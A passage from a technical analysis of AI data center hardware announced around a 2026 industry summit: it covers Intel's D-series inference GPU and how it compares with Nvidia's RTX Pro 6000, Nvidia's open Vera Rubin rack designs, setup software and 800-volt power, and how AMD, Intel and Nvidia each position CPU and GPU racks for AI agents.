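|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 19 | 13 | 54 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 72 | 5.4 | 87 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 224 | 3.5 | 224 |
| 90 | 3.1 | 281 | 3.1 | 281 |

Serving 90 users fills the GPU's memory. The dense model then produces 56 times as much total output as it does with one user, while each user waits only 60% longer for a token. The arithmetic for 90 tokens would take about 41 milliseconds, still far less than the 320 milliseconds the GPU needs to read all its memory.

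The sparse model loses its advantage as the number of users grows. Different tokens need different parameters, so with 64 users the GPU has to read nearly all the parameters. In practice, tokens share parameters more often than they would if the parameters were chosen at random, so the advantage shrinks more slowly, but it still disappears. On a single card, a sparse model of this size can therefore reply quickly to a few users, but its replies slow down as more users are added.

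Intel proposes to use the idle arithmetic units for speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Mohan and Jiang collected published results in which sparse models produced 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass. If a dense model did as well, its 5 tokens per second would become roughly 15 to 25.

The benefit for a sparse model with one user is less clear. To check eight guesses at once, the GPU has to read the parameters that each guess uses. If those parameters were chosen at random, the GPU would read 57% of the model, and each pass would take 114 milliseconds. It would then generate 25 to 43 tokens per second, fewer than the 50 it could reach without guessing. Neighboring tokens probably share many parameters, so the real speed should be higher. But Intel's slides show only how many guesses the models accepted, not measured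 speed, so they don't show whether guessing helps in this case.

Adding cards is a more reliable way to speed up replies. Eight cards can each read an eighth of the model at the same time, which cuts the dense model's reading time from 200 milliseconds to 25. But the cards have to exchange results over PCIe. If the model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer at 20 microseconds each, that adds 4 milliseconds. The total is 29 milliseconds per token, for a limit of about 34 tokens per second. The eight GPUs would draw up to 2.8 kilowatts, compared with 350 watts for one.

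The combined memory of eight cards also supports Intel's claim about models with more than a trillion parameters. Even eight of Intel's own cards would have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough to store a trillion parameters at 8 bits each with 280 gigabytes left for other data.

### How does it compare with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000?

Martin compared the D-series with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which also fits ordinary servers. On paper, Nvidia's card is faster, but Intel's has more memory and uses less power.

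| | Intel D-series | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 160 or 480 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | About 1.6 TB/s |
| Peak FP8 speed, as advertised | 1.3 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Probable peak FP8 speed without sparsity | 1.3 petaflops | 1 petaflop |
| Peak FP4 speed, as advertised | Not disclosed | 4 petaflops |
| Maximum power | 350 watts | 600 watts |
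| Advertised FP8 speed per watt | 3.7 teraflops | 3.3 teraflops |
| Probable FP8 speed per watt without sparsity | 3.7 teraflops | 1.7 teraflops |

Intel's chip supports FP4, according to Mohan and Jiang's slides, although Martin treated FP4 support as an advantage of Nvidia's card. Intel hasn't said how fast the chip is in that format. Even if it's no faster than in FP8, storing parameters at 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the memory they need and could nearly double decoding speed for one user.

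The advertised speeds are probably not comparable because of sparsity, a hardware feature that skips zeros in a model's parameters. This is different from the sparse models described above. If two of every four parameters are zero, Nvidia's hardware can skip them and double its peak speed. Developers have to prepare a model specially to benefit from this, and most don't.

Nvidia normally quotes the peak AI speeds of its RTX cards with sparsity, and the 2 and 4 petaflops here are almost certainly sparse figures too. A model that doesn't use sparsity would then get at most 1 and 2 petaflops, respectively.

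Intel's announcement doesn't mention sparsity, but the chip's design suggests that 1.3 petaflops doesn't depend on it. The chip has 32 cores, each of which performs 64 64-bit (FP64) multiply-and-add operations per cycle. ServerNews gave its total FP64 speed as 10.2 teraflops, which implies a clock speed of about 2.5 gigahertz. At that speed, each core must perform about 16,400 8-bit operations per cycle to reach 1.3 petaflops. A core in Intel's earlier Battlemage GPUs performs 4,096 without sparsity. Intel has since made the matrix units four times as deep, which raises that number to 16,384 and accounts for the full 1.3 petaflops.

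If both inferences are right, Intel's card is about 30% faster than Nvidia's at ordinary FP8 arithmetic instead of 35% slower, and its advantage per watt grows from 11% to about 120%. This would shorten prefill but make little difference to decoding when serving only a few users, because the two cards have nearly the same bandwidth.

Capacity matters more for large models. The 300-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs four of Nvidia's cards, which together can draw 2.4 kilowatts. With their combined bandwidth, they could generate about 21 tokens per second for one user from the dense version, four times as many as a single 480-gigabyte Intel card. But Intel's card would use about a seventh of the power, so it would produce more tokens per watt.

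The difference is also large for long conversations. The 119,000-token conversation with Llama 3.3 70B from the earlier example would need about 20 gigabytes if the server stored its intermediate results at 8 bits. With the model also at 8 bits, Nvidia's card has room for one such conversation and Intel's own card has room for four. A 480-gigabyte card could hold about 20 such conversations.

### What have tests shown?

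Intel published benchmark results in November at the SC26 supercomputing conference, comparing its D270 with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 on four methods of pricing financial options. The D270 was between 1.92 and 5.9 times as fast, according to Killian's *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (2026). *Bemutatkozott az Intel Crescent Island GPU-ja* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) gives the average as 4.5 times.

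These results are a poor guide to AI performance. Killian attributed the gap mainly to FP64, a high-precision format that many financial and scientific programs need. Intel's chip runs FP64 at full rate, while Nvidia's card runs it at a small fraction of its normal speed. Language models don't use FP64, so a bank could reasonably buy the D270 for risk calculations and a different card for its chatbot.

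Intel's AI results were much closer. HardverFokusz.hu reported 29% lower latency and 1.12 times the throughput, apparently against the same Nvidia card. A small lead is plausible for two cards with similar bandwidth. If both cards drew their maximum power, Intel's would have produced about 1.9 times as many tokens per watt, which would be valuable to a company short of electricity.

However, the report didn't specify the model, the number of users or the length of the prompts, and any of these could change the result. For example, a model that just exceeds 96 gigabytes would favor Intel, while one in FP4 might favor Nvidia. Intel ran the tests itself, and no independent test of the D270 appears to have come out by early December.

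### Which workloads suit the card?

In *Intel bets the next phase of AI belongs to the rightsized system*, Kerravala (2026) called LPDDR "the right trade for inference" because operators often struggle to fit a model and its context into memory. That is a good argument for some kinds of inference, but not all. ServerNews reported that Intel considers memory per watt and per dollar more important than peak bandwidth for serving models. Intel's card has about 0.46 gigabytes per watt and a 480-gigabyte card would have 1.4, compared with 0.16 for Nvidia's. Memory per dollar is impossible to calculate without a price.

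The card suits work that uses large open models and doesn't need quick results. For example, an insurance company might want to summarize its old claims files with a 300-billion-parameter model that it runs in its own building. A full 480-gigabyte card, at the 281 tokens per second calculated above, could generate about 24 million tokens a day. Real output would be lower because the card also has to process the files. But the card would need only one slot in an ordinary server, and the company could wait several minutes for each summary.

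The card is also well suited to long inputs, especially when people return to the same conversation. Between a user's questions, the conversation's intermediate results take up memory but no bandwidth. Keeping them on the card avoids repeating the prefill. Reprocessing 119,000 tokens would take at least 5.5 seconds for a sparse model that uses 30 billion parameters per token, and almost a minute for a dense model with 300 billion.

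A company could also use the memory for many small models. Thirty models with 8 billion parameters each, stored at 8 bits, would fill half of a 480-gigabyte card. Any one of them could generate up to 190 tokens per second while the others were idle. Small models are the most plausible way to meet Intel's goal of serving robots and other uses that need quick responses, because a robot relying on a 300-billion-parameter model would often have to wait.

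A card with HBM is a better choice than the D-series for fast replies to a single user from a large model. AMD's MI350P probably reads its memory more than 2.5 times as fast, so it would generate text correspondingly faster with any model that fits. The D-series is also a poor choice for interactive coding agents that use a large dense model, because each task involves many calls in a row.

The D-series is not practical for training large models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At its peak FP8 speed, one D270 would need more than four years to train a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, a small amount of text by current standards. Each Rubin GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has a theoretical speed of 17.5 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. That is about 13 times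 the D270's peak, and the rack's links between GPUs are much faster than PCIe. Intel markets the D-series only for inference, although customers could probably use it to make small adjustments to existing models.

### Gaudi and the software problem

Intel has tried to enter this market before. In 2019 it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, which designed the Gaudi line of AI accelerators. Intel hoped to sell $500 million worth of Gaudi chips in 2024, but said in October that it would miss the target, partly because customers found the software hard to use. A few months later it decided not to sell Falcon Shores, Gaudi's planned successor. Intel still presented a Gaudi 3 rack design alongside Crescent Island at the 2025 summit, according to StorageReview's *Intel Targets AI inference at OCP 2025 with Crescent Island GPU*.

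This history gives customers reason to hesitate, since they might spend months adapting their software to a product that Intel then abandons, and the software might not work well. Gaudi and the D-series have different architectures, so low-level code for one doesn't run on the other, and companies that adapted their software to Gaudi would have to redo part of that work.

Intel has responded to the first concern by promising to release a new data center GPU every year. It also builds its laptop, workstation and data center GPUs on the same Xe architecture, which makes the D-series harder to abandon completely because Intel needs much of the same software for its PC business. Intel could still keep the architecture and cancel its data center products, however, and the yearly schedule will be more convincing once a second D-series chip arrives on time.

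The software concern is mainly about CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Developers have spent almost twenty years writing and tuning CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on a GPU, and these don't run on Intel's hardware. But many companies never write kernels themselves and instead use PyTorch, a library for building and running models, or a program such as vLLM, which serves models to users. ServerNews reported that the D270 will work with both, as well as with SGLang, another serving program, and Triton, a language for writing kernels for different brands of GPU.

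A company that runs a popular open model in vLLM may need little new code to switch to the D-series. Intel also promises day-one support for some new models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer. Companies with their own CUDA kernels face much more work. Intel says developers can move code from its Arc Pro workstation cards to the D-series without rewriting kernels, but that mostly helps developers who already use Intel GPUs, a far smaller group than CUDA developers.

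Companies can try the software on Arc Pro cards before they can buy a D270. Intel was already using the B-series versions to develop and test its software in October 2025. But according to Mohan and Jiang's comparison, the B-series architecture has no hardware support for FP8 or FP4, the formats that customers will most likely use for large models on the D270. Its matrix units are also a quarter as deep, so kernels that run well on an Arc Pro card may need retuning for the D270. Some bugs and slow kernels will therefore show up only on the D270, which makes the work of the companies that now have samples especially important.

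## What did Nvidia open, and what did it keep?

Nvidia published designs for the rack and trays that hold its Vera Rubin chips, along with source code for software that sets up and tests such racks. It kept control of the chips, CUDA, and NVLink, the connection between the GPUs in a rack. Other manufacturers can now build more of an Nvidia rack from public documents, but they still depend on Nvidia for the parts that run AI models.

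### Four programs for setting up racks

The software is part of DSX AI Factory, Nvidia's platform for designing and operating AI data centers. *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the four components that Nvidia added in October. Nvidia based them on its experience with DGX Cloud, its own cloud service, and intends them for cloud providers whose customers share hardware. Some work with Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines.

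| Component | Job | Repository on GitHub | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config Manager | Configures network switches | dsx-ai-factory/nv-config-manager | Open source, terms unconfirmed |
| Cluster Readiness Engine | Stress-tests groups of GPU servers | NVIDIA/cluster-readiness-engine | Apache 2.0 |
| Rack Management Service | Controls a rack's power and firmware | NVIDIA/nv-rms-client (client library) | Open source, terms unconfirmed |
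| Cluster API Provider for NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller | Turns bare servers into Kubernetes clusters | dsx-ai-factory/infra-controller (the controller it works with) | Apache 2.0 for the controller; provider's terms unconfirmed |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and it includes a license to the contributors' patents. It covers the Readiness Engine (NVIDIA, 2026) and the Infrastructure Controller (NVIDIA, *NICo*). The introductory documentation for Config Manager and the Rack Management Service doesn't name a license, so a company should read the license files before building a product on either one.

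### From delivery to the first job

Suppose a cloud provider buys a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The four components would act at different points:

1. Before the rack arrives, staff enter the parts they expect into the Infrastructure Controller. NVIDIA's *Rack-Level Administration* puts this step first so that the software can later compare the list with what it finds.
2. Technicians connect the rack to power, coolant and the network. A new switch needs only power and a management cable before Config Manager can load its firmware, settings and user accounts, according to NVIDIA's *I want to…*. Staff can also use Config Manager to check the cabling.
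3. The Infrastructure Controller detects the machines and checks them against the list. The Rack Management Service turns on the trays and updates their firmware. The controller also uses it to set up the NVLink connections, as NVIDIA describes in its release notes.
4. The Cluster API Provider requests servers from the Infrastructure Controller and joins them into a Kubernetes cluster. The controller can prepare a server for a customer, but NVIDIA lists building clusters among the jobs it does not do.
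5. The Cluster Readiness Engine runs communication tests and training jobs on the new servers, and keeps them out of service until they pass.
6. Customers' jobs start. A separate program, NVSentinel, watches for faults and can take a server out of use. After a repair, the Readiness Engine tests it again.

Nvidia says the fourth component cuts the time needed to turn bare servers into a working cluster from days to hours. 电子产品世界's *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026) reported that claim but found no independent performance data. It also described Config Manager as a developer preview, so a cautious provider might not want to run a large network with it yet.

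The testing step is probably the most valuable for training, where all the GPUs in a job wait for the slowest. If one GPU in a 1,000-GPU job runs at 80% of its normal speed, the whole job may slow to 80%, which wastes as much capacity as losing 200 GPUs. The slow GPU can still pass a basic health check and show high utilization.

To find the cause, the Readiness Engine splits a failing group and tests the parts separately. Six rounds of halving are enough to find one bad server among 64. The method works less well for a fault in the connection between two servers, because the fault can disappear when the test puts them in different halves.

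The Rack Management Service is open source, but it recognizes only three families of rack, all from Nvidia, and rejects parts that don't match the rack's family, according to NVIDIA's *Glossary*. The glossary includes the new Vera Rubin NVL72, but NVIDIA's *Overview* lists only the older GB200 and GB300 racks as supported, so operators should check before using the software with the newest rack. The service controls compute trays and power shelves through Redfish, an industry standard, but it controls NVLink switches through Nvidia's own interfaces. AMD or one of its customers would have to write new code to manage a Helios rack with it.

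On 13 October, Nvidia opened the full Run:ai platform, which divides GPUs among users and jobs (NVIDIA, 2026). In November it also opened NVIDIA Kubernetes Engine and NVIDIA Kubernetes Recipes. The company told Kerner (2026) that these would not replace mainstream versions of Kubernetes.

In November, Nvidia went further and gave OpenShell, a program that restricts what AI agents can do, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Kubernetes. According to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026), the organizations building OpenShell into their products would govern it. The repositories for the October components are in GitHub accounts named after Nvidia and its DSX platform, so Nvidia presumably still decides which changes to accept. Under Apache 2.0, a company that disagrees can start its own version but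 has to maintain it alone.

### The Vera Rubin rack and MGX 1.2

The hardware contribution uses MGX, Nvidia's architecture for building servers and racks from interchangeable parts. *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026) describes MGX 1.2, the new version of the specification, which supports racks of up to 250 kilowatts and sets common power and cooling connections. The Vera CPU rack also uses MGX.

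The liquid connections are "blind-mate", meaning that they join as a technician slides the equipment into place, so nobody has to reach behind the rack to attach hoses. The couplings have to line up precisely because a technician can't easily see a bad connection at the back. A detailed public specification is therefore useful, since a tray from one manufacturer may have to fit a rack from another.

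The fanless Vera Rubin tray also has no cables or hoses inside, which shortens an assembly job that used to take hours, according to NVIDIA. MGX 1.2 has configurable bays for network and storage connections, so a manufacturer can change those connections without redesigning the tray. MGX 1.2 also supports 19-inch equipment directly, which helps companies that want to put ordinary switches or servers in the same rack.

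A shared specification does not guarantee that the parts will work together. 电子产品世界 pointed out that opening the design moves some of the testing from Nvidia to the companies that adopt it. If a server maker combines one supplier's couplings with another's power bar, it has to test them for leaks and overheating itself. Good documentation and test equipment could matter as much as the drawings.

The contribution may also omit the Vera Rubin switch tray, which holds the NVLink switches. The GB200 designs that Nvidia gave OCP in 2024 included the switch trays, but the 2026 announcement mentions only "key" rack and compute tray designs. If the switch tray design is missing, manufacturers will need Nvidia's private documents to build a complete system.

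Vera Rubin is further along than most of the hardware at the summit. NVIDIA (2026) said in May that it was ramping into full production. In July, Roach (2026) saw a rack running OpenAI workloads at an Nvidia lab (*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*). But in October Nvidia gave no general availability date for Vera Rubin systems, and a published design does not show that customers have deployed large numbers of racks.

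### Why Nvidia wants 800 volts

MGX 1.2 includes a liquid-cooled busbar, the metal bar that distributes power inside a rack, rated for 5,000 amperes. Racks usually distribute direct current at 48 to 54 volts, according to 张, in *英伟达开放Vera Rubin机架设计，AI数据中心标准之争提前打响*. At 50 volts, the busbar can carry exactly the 250 kilowatts that the specification allows:

Current = power ÷ voltage = 250,000 watts ÷ 50 volts = 5,000 amperes

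At 800 volts, the same power requires only about 310 amperes. The difference matters because the heat in a conductor rises with the square of the current. The table uses an illustrative busbar resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm.

| Rack power | Current at 50 volts | Heat in the busbar | Current at 800 volts | Heat in the busbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 kW | 5,000 A | 500 W | 313 A | 2 W |
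| 1 MW | 20,000 A | 8,000 W | 1,250 A | 31 W |

The main reason to change is that the busbar's heat collects in one piece of metal, and more powerful racks need much more copper to control it. Saving energy matters less, because even 500 watts is only 0.2% of a 250-kilowatt rack's power. Liquid cooling makes 5,000 amperes manageable, but a 1-megawatt rack at 50 volts would need a far larger bar, which would take up space the operator wants for GPUs.

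In Nvidia's plan, equipment outside the rack converts alternating current from the grid to 800-volt direct current and sends it to the rack. Converters in the rack then reduce the voltage in stages to the roughly 1 volt that processors use. The design moves some bulky power equipment away from the GPUs, but the converters in the rack have to handle a much larger voltage drop.

Safety is the main drawback of 800-volt direct current. People can generally work near 50-volt equipment with little risk of dangerous shock, but 800 volts can kill. Direct current also makes electrical arcs harder to stop, because it doesn't fall to zero many times a second as alternating current does. Data centers will need different breakers and connectors, and new training for staff. Nvidia's summit program included a session on protection and fault management in 800-volt systems.

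The 800-volt technology is only slightly past the design stage. Roach saw Nvidia demonstrate it in its lab. A year earlier, Nvidia had linked it to Kyber, a future rack design that will connect 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. At the 2026 summit, Visionbay announced plans for K-1, an 800-volt data center platform with power and cooling systems from Vertiv. Mitchell reported that K-1 would let operators introduce the higher voltage in stages instead of redesigning a whole site.

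### Joint specifications and networking

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta published version 0.7 of the Open Data Center Specification, which covers the power, cooling and physical layout of large AI sites. The version number suggests the document may still change. Nvidia and AMD now share a design for the building, though they continue to use different racks.

A second document, the Grid Resilience Specification, comes from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It says AI sites should stay connected to the grid during a disturbance, respond automatically and return to nearly full load in less than two seconds. If a 1-gigawatt site disconnected after a brief voltage drop, the grid would suddenly have a power surplus about equal to a large nuclear reactor's output, which could widen a small fault.

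Nvidia and Cisco announced USFP, a standard for the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light for optical cables. Each module has 16 lanes with a target speed of 400 gigabits per second each, or 6.4 terabits per second in total. A common current module has eight lanes at 200 gigabits per second, or 1.6 terabits in total, which fits the companies' claim of four times the bandwidth density. *英伟达开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (杨, 2026) puts the improvement in energy efficiency at about 1.3 times.

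Nvidia also plans to support Falcon, Google's method for moving data reliably over Ethernet, in its future ConnectX-10 network cards and BlueField processors. Network cards from the two companies could then communicate directly over Falcon.

Meta will use Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch chip in a switch called N-IceCube, which will run Meta's open-source network software. Each chip handles 102.4 terabits per second. Nvidia's Multiplane technology spreads each GPU's traffic over up to eight separate networks, which makes very large clusters easier to connect.

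The benefit comes from having more, slower ports on each switch. If each GPU needs 1.6 terabits per second, a switch can support 64 ports, and a standard two-layer network can connect 64 × 64/2 = 2,048 GPUs. With eight networks, each GPU needs 200 gigabits per second from each one. The same switch can then support 512 ports, and each two-layer network can connect 512 × 512/2 = 131,072 GPUs. That is consistent with Nvidia's claim of more than 100,000 GPUs with fewer layers of switches, though the operator has to buy and manage eight networks instead of one.

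### What stays closed

| Part of the system | What other companies can use | What Nvidia controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rack and compute tray | Published designs and connections | The Nvidia chips inside |
| Setup software | Source code | The official versions and the firmware for its own chips |
| GPU connection | Access through NVLink Fusion | NVLink technology |
| Chips | Finished products | Designs and sales |
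| GPU programming | CUDA, on Nvidia GPUs | CUDA's core software |

Nvidia did not release the designs of its Rubin GPUs or Vera CPUs, so OCP's patent promise does not cover copies of them.

NVLink is harder to classify as open or closed. According to Nvidia's summit page, NVLink Fusion lets other companies connect their own CPUs and accelerators to its platform. This could save a chip designer years of work on a GPU network. But Nvidia offers this access as a product, so companies that use it depend on Nvidia's terms. The "interoperable" rack interconnect in MGX 1.2 refers to rack infrastructure and doesn't imply that NVLink is open. A connector can follow a public design even if the signals that pass through it are proprietary.

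Nvidia did not include CUDA in the October release. It had released more than 900 software projects on GitHub by 2024, and the Readiness Engine's communication tests use one of its open-source libraries, NCCL. But NCCL depends on CUDA, so its source code is of limited use to someone with AMD or Intel GPUs. The software problem Intel faces with its D-series GPU is therefore no smaller than it was before the summit.

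How much the release helps depends on what a company makes. A manufacturer of coolant couplings can use the specification immediately and sell the same part to many customers. A server maker can build trays but has to buy Nvidia's chips to fill them. AMD could use the published rails, power bar and couplings to put its GPUs in an MGX rack, but it would need its own GPU network and management software.

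### Faster construction or an Nvidia standard?

Nvidia argues that data centers now take too long to build. Joe DeLaere, who leads its AI infrastructure solutions, told Dotson (2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*) that the industry's bottleneck is "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories". With a shared design, suppliers can start work earlier and make larger batches, and operators can swap one manufacturer's part for another's. Nvidia says that more than 200 partners have adopted MGX designs, and that suppliers in over 350 factories across 30 countries are working on Vera Rubin.

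Those numbers show that the design is popular, but not that openness made construction faster. Most of these suppliers would want to work with the leading AI chip company even if it shared its designs only under private agreements. A comparison of build times at similar sites with and without MGX would be better evidence. A shared rack design also doesn't relieve the shortages of memory and circuit boards or get a site connected to the grid sooner.

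张 reported that industry analysts see the release as an attempt to build the AI data center market around Nvidia's own designs before other standards take hold. The market is large enough to justify the effort. The research firm IDC expects spending on equipment that meets OCP standards to reach $892 billion in 2030, up from $154 billion in 2025.

Another recent Nvidia program supports this reading. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026), published four days before the summit, describes technical requirements that Nvidia set for batteries and liquid cooling systems. Hitachi Energy, Tesla and Vertiv are among the companies involved. Anyone may be able to build from an open specification, but a supplier may still want Nvidia's approval before trying to sell to Nvidia's customers.

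Both readings are probably right. Nvidia has opened the parts it needs many other companies to make, such as racks, pipes and power bars. More competition in those parts lowers costs and helps Nvidia sell more GPUs. It has kept the parts where it faces less competition and makes most of its money. Customers still benefit from cheaper, more interchangeable equipment, and a public design is better for Nvidia's rivals than a secret one.

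The long-term risk for those rivals is that operators will design data center halls around MGX racks. Owners may replace AI chips after about five years, but power lines and cooling pipes can last for decades, and a hall designed for MGX could be awkward for AMD's double-width Helios racks. The building specification that AMD helped write could reduce this problem if its final version accommodates both types of rack.

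## How did each company position itself for agents and inference?

AMD, Intel and Nvidia agree that agents mainly need accelerators to run the model and many CPU cores to run the tools. They disagree about how buyers should combine the two, and each company's advice favors the products it already sells. AMD tells customers to choose their own mix of chips. Intel tells them to send each request to the smallest system that can handle it, and Nvidia tells them to design the whole data center as one machine.

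### Revenue and market share

Nvidia's data center revenue is far larger than AMD's or Intel's. For the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia reported about $62 billion, AMD $5.4 billion and Intel $4.7 billion. (Nvidia's quarter ended in late January 2026.) Demand for CPUs has risen since then, but Martin still placed Nvidia far ahead in AI infrastructure at the time of the summit.

AMD and Intel are much stronger in server CPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Server processor market* (2026) contrasts the 46% of revenue AMD claims in this market with 8% five years earlier. The older figure seems to be a share of processors shipped, so the comparison may exaggerate the rise. If both figures cover only x86 chips, they exclude Arm processors such as Nvidia's Vera, and Intel has nearly all of the other 54%. AMD usually takes its share figures from Mercury Research, an independent firm. The article was part of SiliconANGLE's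 coverage of an AMD event and carries a disclosure notice.

张 reported that IDC expects spending on equipment that meets OCP standards to reach about $800 billion in 2029, up from the $295 billion it forecast a year earlier. The new figures imply growth of about 51% a year from 2025 to 2029, then only about 12% in 2030. This spending could go to Nvidia as well as its rivals, because racks that follow the designs Nvidia gave OCP presumably count too.

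AMD's forecasts have risen similarly. A year before its July launch event, AMD expected the accelerator market to reach $500 billion in 2028, as Fierce Network pointed out. It now expects $1.4 trillion in 2030, over 50% more than IDC expects buyers to spend on all OCP-type equipment that year. The two forecasts cover different products, but a buyer shouldn't rely much on either.

### AMD: match the hardware to the work

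AMD begins its case with the variety of agents. In the announcement Gibson published, Lisa Su said that no single company has all the best parts and that AMD wants to make it easy to combine different kinds of chips in one data center.

Agents vary as much as AMD says, but that doesn't mean every customer needs a carefully chosen mix. Suppose an operator has two kinds of agent, each using half of the operator's GPUs. One needs 16 CPU cores per GPU and the other needs 96.

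- If every GPU has 16 cores, the GPUs that serve the second kind of agent run at a sixth of their capacity.
- If every GPU has 96 cores, 80 of them sit idle beside each GPU that serves the first kind. At AMD's list price, those idle cores cost about $4,600 per GPU.
- If all the agents share one pool of CPUs, the operator needs an average of 56 cores per GPU.

Buying too many CPUs wastes much less money than buying too few, because too few can leave GPUs idle, and each GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. A large operator can avoid most of the waste by sharing CPUs among many kinds of agents. AMD's flexible designs are more useful to a company with one or two racks, which has fewer kinds of work to share CPUs among.

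Su's argument for mixed systems also covers more than Helion does. Both of AMD's example Helion racks use AMD processors throughout, and neither includes a purpose-built ASIC. A customer can still mix suppliers across a data center, because a CPU-only rack can send requests to any company's accelerators. AMD has a good commercial reason to favor mixed systems, because they let it sell CPUs to customers who have already chosen Nvidia's GPUs or designed their own chips.

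AMD also sells a complete alternative, its Helios GPU racks. In July, AMD (2026) said that the racks were in production and that leading AI companies would deploy them at gigawatt scale. Fierce Network listed large deals with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but warned about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. AMD owns a stake in Anthropic, for example. Such a deal produces real orders, but it is weaker evidence that the customer would have chosen AMD on price and performance alone.

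### Intel: put every prompt in its place

Intel argues that companies overpay by sending every request to a frontier model. In its plan, as Kerravala described it, software would assess how much intelligence each request requires, how long its context is and how quickly the user needs an answer. It would also consider cost, energy use and whether the data may leave the company. Difficult research might go to a frontier model in the cloud, while a routine summary could go to a smaller open model nearby. The token router in AMD's Helion is based on much the same idea.

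As evidence of demand, Intel cited figures from Vercel AI Gateway, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Open models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from about 31% in early July 2026 to about 78% in late September. Kerravala cautioned that one gateway isn't the whole market, but said the trend matched conversations with dozens of companies moving to open models.

The increase is large, but it supports only part of Intel's argument. Developers who use a gateway can change models easily, so they probably switch sooner than other customers. The figures also measure tokens rather than spending. If open models cost a fifth as much per token, their share of spending would have risen from 8% to 41%, and closed models would still have received most of the money. The percentages don't show that people stopped using closed models, either. If total traffic roughly tripled,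 developers used almost as many closed-model tokens in September as in July.

More importantly for Intel, gateway requests generally go to models that cloud companies host. The figures therefore show that developers want open models, but not that they want to run them on their own hardware.

Kerravala wrote that if Intel is right about inference and agents, its turnaround "gets a second engine at exactly the right time". Kerravala runs a consulting firm, and such firms often work for the technology companies they write about. The column is most useful as a clear statement of Intel's strategy, because its evidence comes mainly from Intel and private conversations.

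Intel advises companies that run models to buy smaller, cooler systems, but it sells much larger ones to companies that run agents in bulk. It said that customers can add its D-series GPUs without special racks or cooling, which is plausible for 350-watt cards. Its largest Xeon racks draw 133 kilowatts, more than many company server rooms can supply to a whole row of cabinets.

### Nvidia: design the data center as one system

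Nvidia says that computing, networking, power, cooling and software should work as "a single optimized system". This argument is strongest where electricity is limited. Suppose a site receives 100 megawatts, and cooling and power conversion use 20. If better planning halves that overhead, computing gets 90 megawatts instead of 80. The owner could then run 12.5% more chips without a larger grid connection, which may take years to get.

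Liang saw the industry moving from standards for single racks toward joint design of entire AI sites. Nvidia continued this strategy ten days after its summit announcements. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes DSX POD, a modular data center that arrives from the factory partly built. Nvidia also published a reference design that combines its Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and BlueField-4 network processors with software that monitors and restricts AI agents.

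A single system can include more than one kind of rack. Joe DeLaere of Nvidia told Dotson that agents need to "execute code" and process data between model calls, and AMD makes the same argument for Helion. Nvidia sells a CPU rack for this work and a separate GPU rack for the model. The difference is that Nvidia wants to supply the processors and network chips in both.

Most of the performance figures Nvidia has offered are for individual chips. Dotson reported Nvidia's claim that Vera is about twice as fast as its previous CPU, Grace, on several tests. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az NVIDIA megosztja a Vera Rubin platformot* (2026), Meta measured twice the performance with Vera in the cloud, and Redpanda measured a 3.5-fold improvement in handling data streams. These results suggest that Vera is a good processor, but to show that the complete system is better, Nvidia would have to compare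 it with one that uses the same GPUs and another company's CPUs, network and rack.

### A hyperscaler with GPU racks already in place

A hypothetical hyperscaler owns ten Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and wants to add capacity for agents. Its 720 GPUs need 69,120 cores at the 96 per GPU in the earlier sizing example. The table assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's cores are both as fast as those in the example.

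| | AMD Helion, CPU-only | Intel Xeon 6+ racks | Nvidia Vera CPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks needed | 3 | 2, or 3 if each core is half as fast | 4 (three would fall 2% short) |
| Main attraction | Many x86 cores, each with two threads | Most cores per rack | Same CPU and rack design as the GPU racks |
| Complete racks in early December 2026 | No clear evidence that they are on sale | Shown by server makers | No shipping date |
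| Still missing | Power figures from AMD and a published specification | Cooling details and results in agents per rack | Total rack power |

The number of racks is too similar to decide the choice, so software is a better basis for it. If the hyperscaler's tools exist only for x86, it would have to compile and test them for Arm before moving them to Vera, which Helion or the Xeon racks would avoid. The Vera rack is attractive if the tools already run on Arm, because the same staff can maintain the same processors in both kinds of rack. Several hyperscalers also design their own Arm server CPUs, so none of the three companies is assured of the order.

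The hyperscaler may not need new racks yet, because its NVL72s already have 44 Vera cores per GPU. If CPU use is as low as Zheng and colleagues measured, half of those cores could run the agents' tools while the other half continue to prepare work for the GPUs. If its agents need more cores, the hyperscaler can test each processor in a few ordinary servers before any of the complete racks are easy to buy.

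### A company with air-cooled rooms

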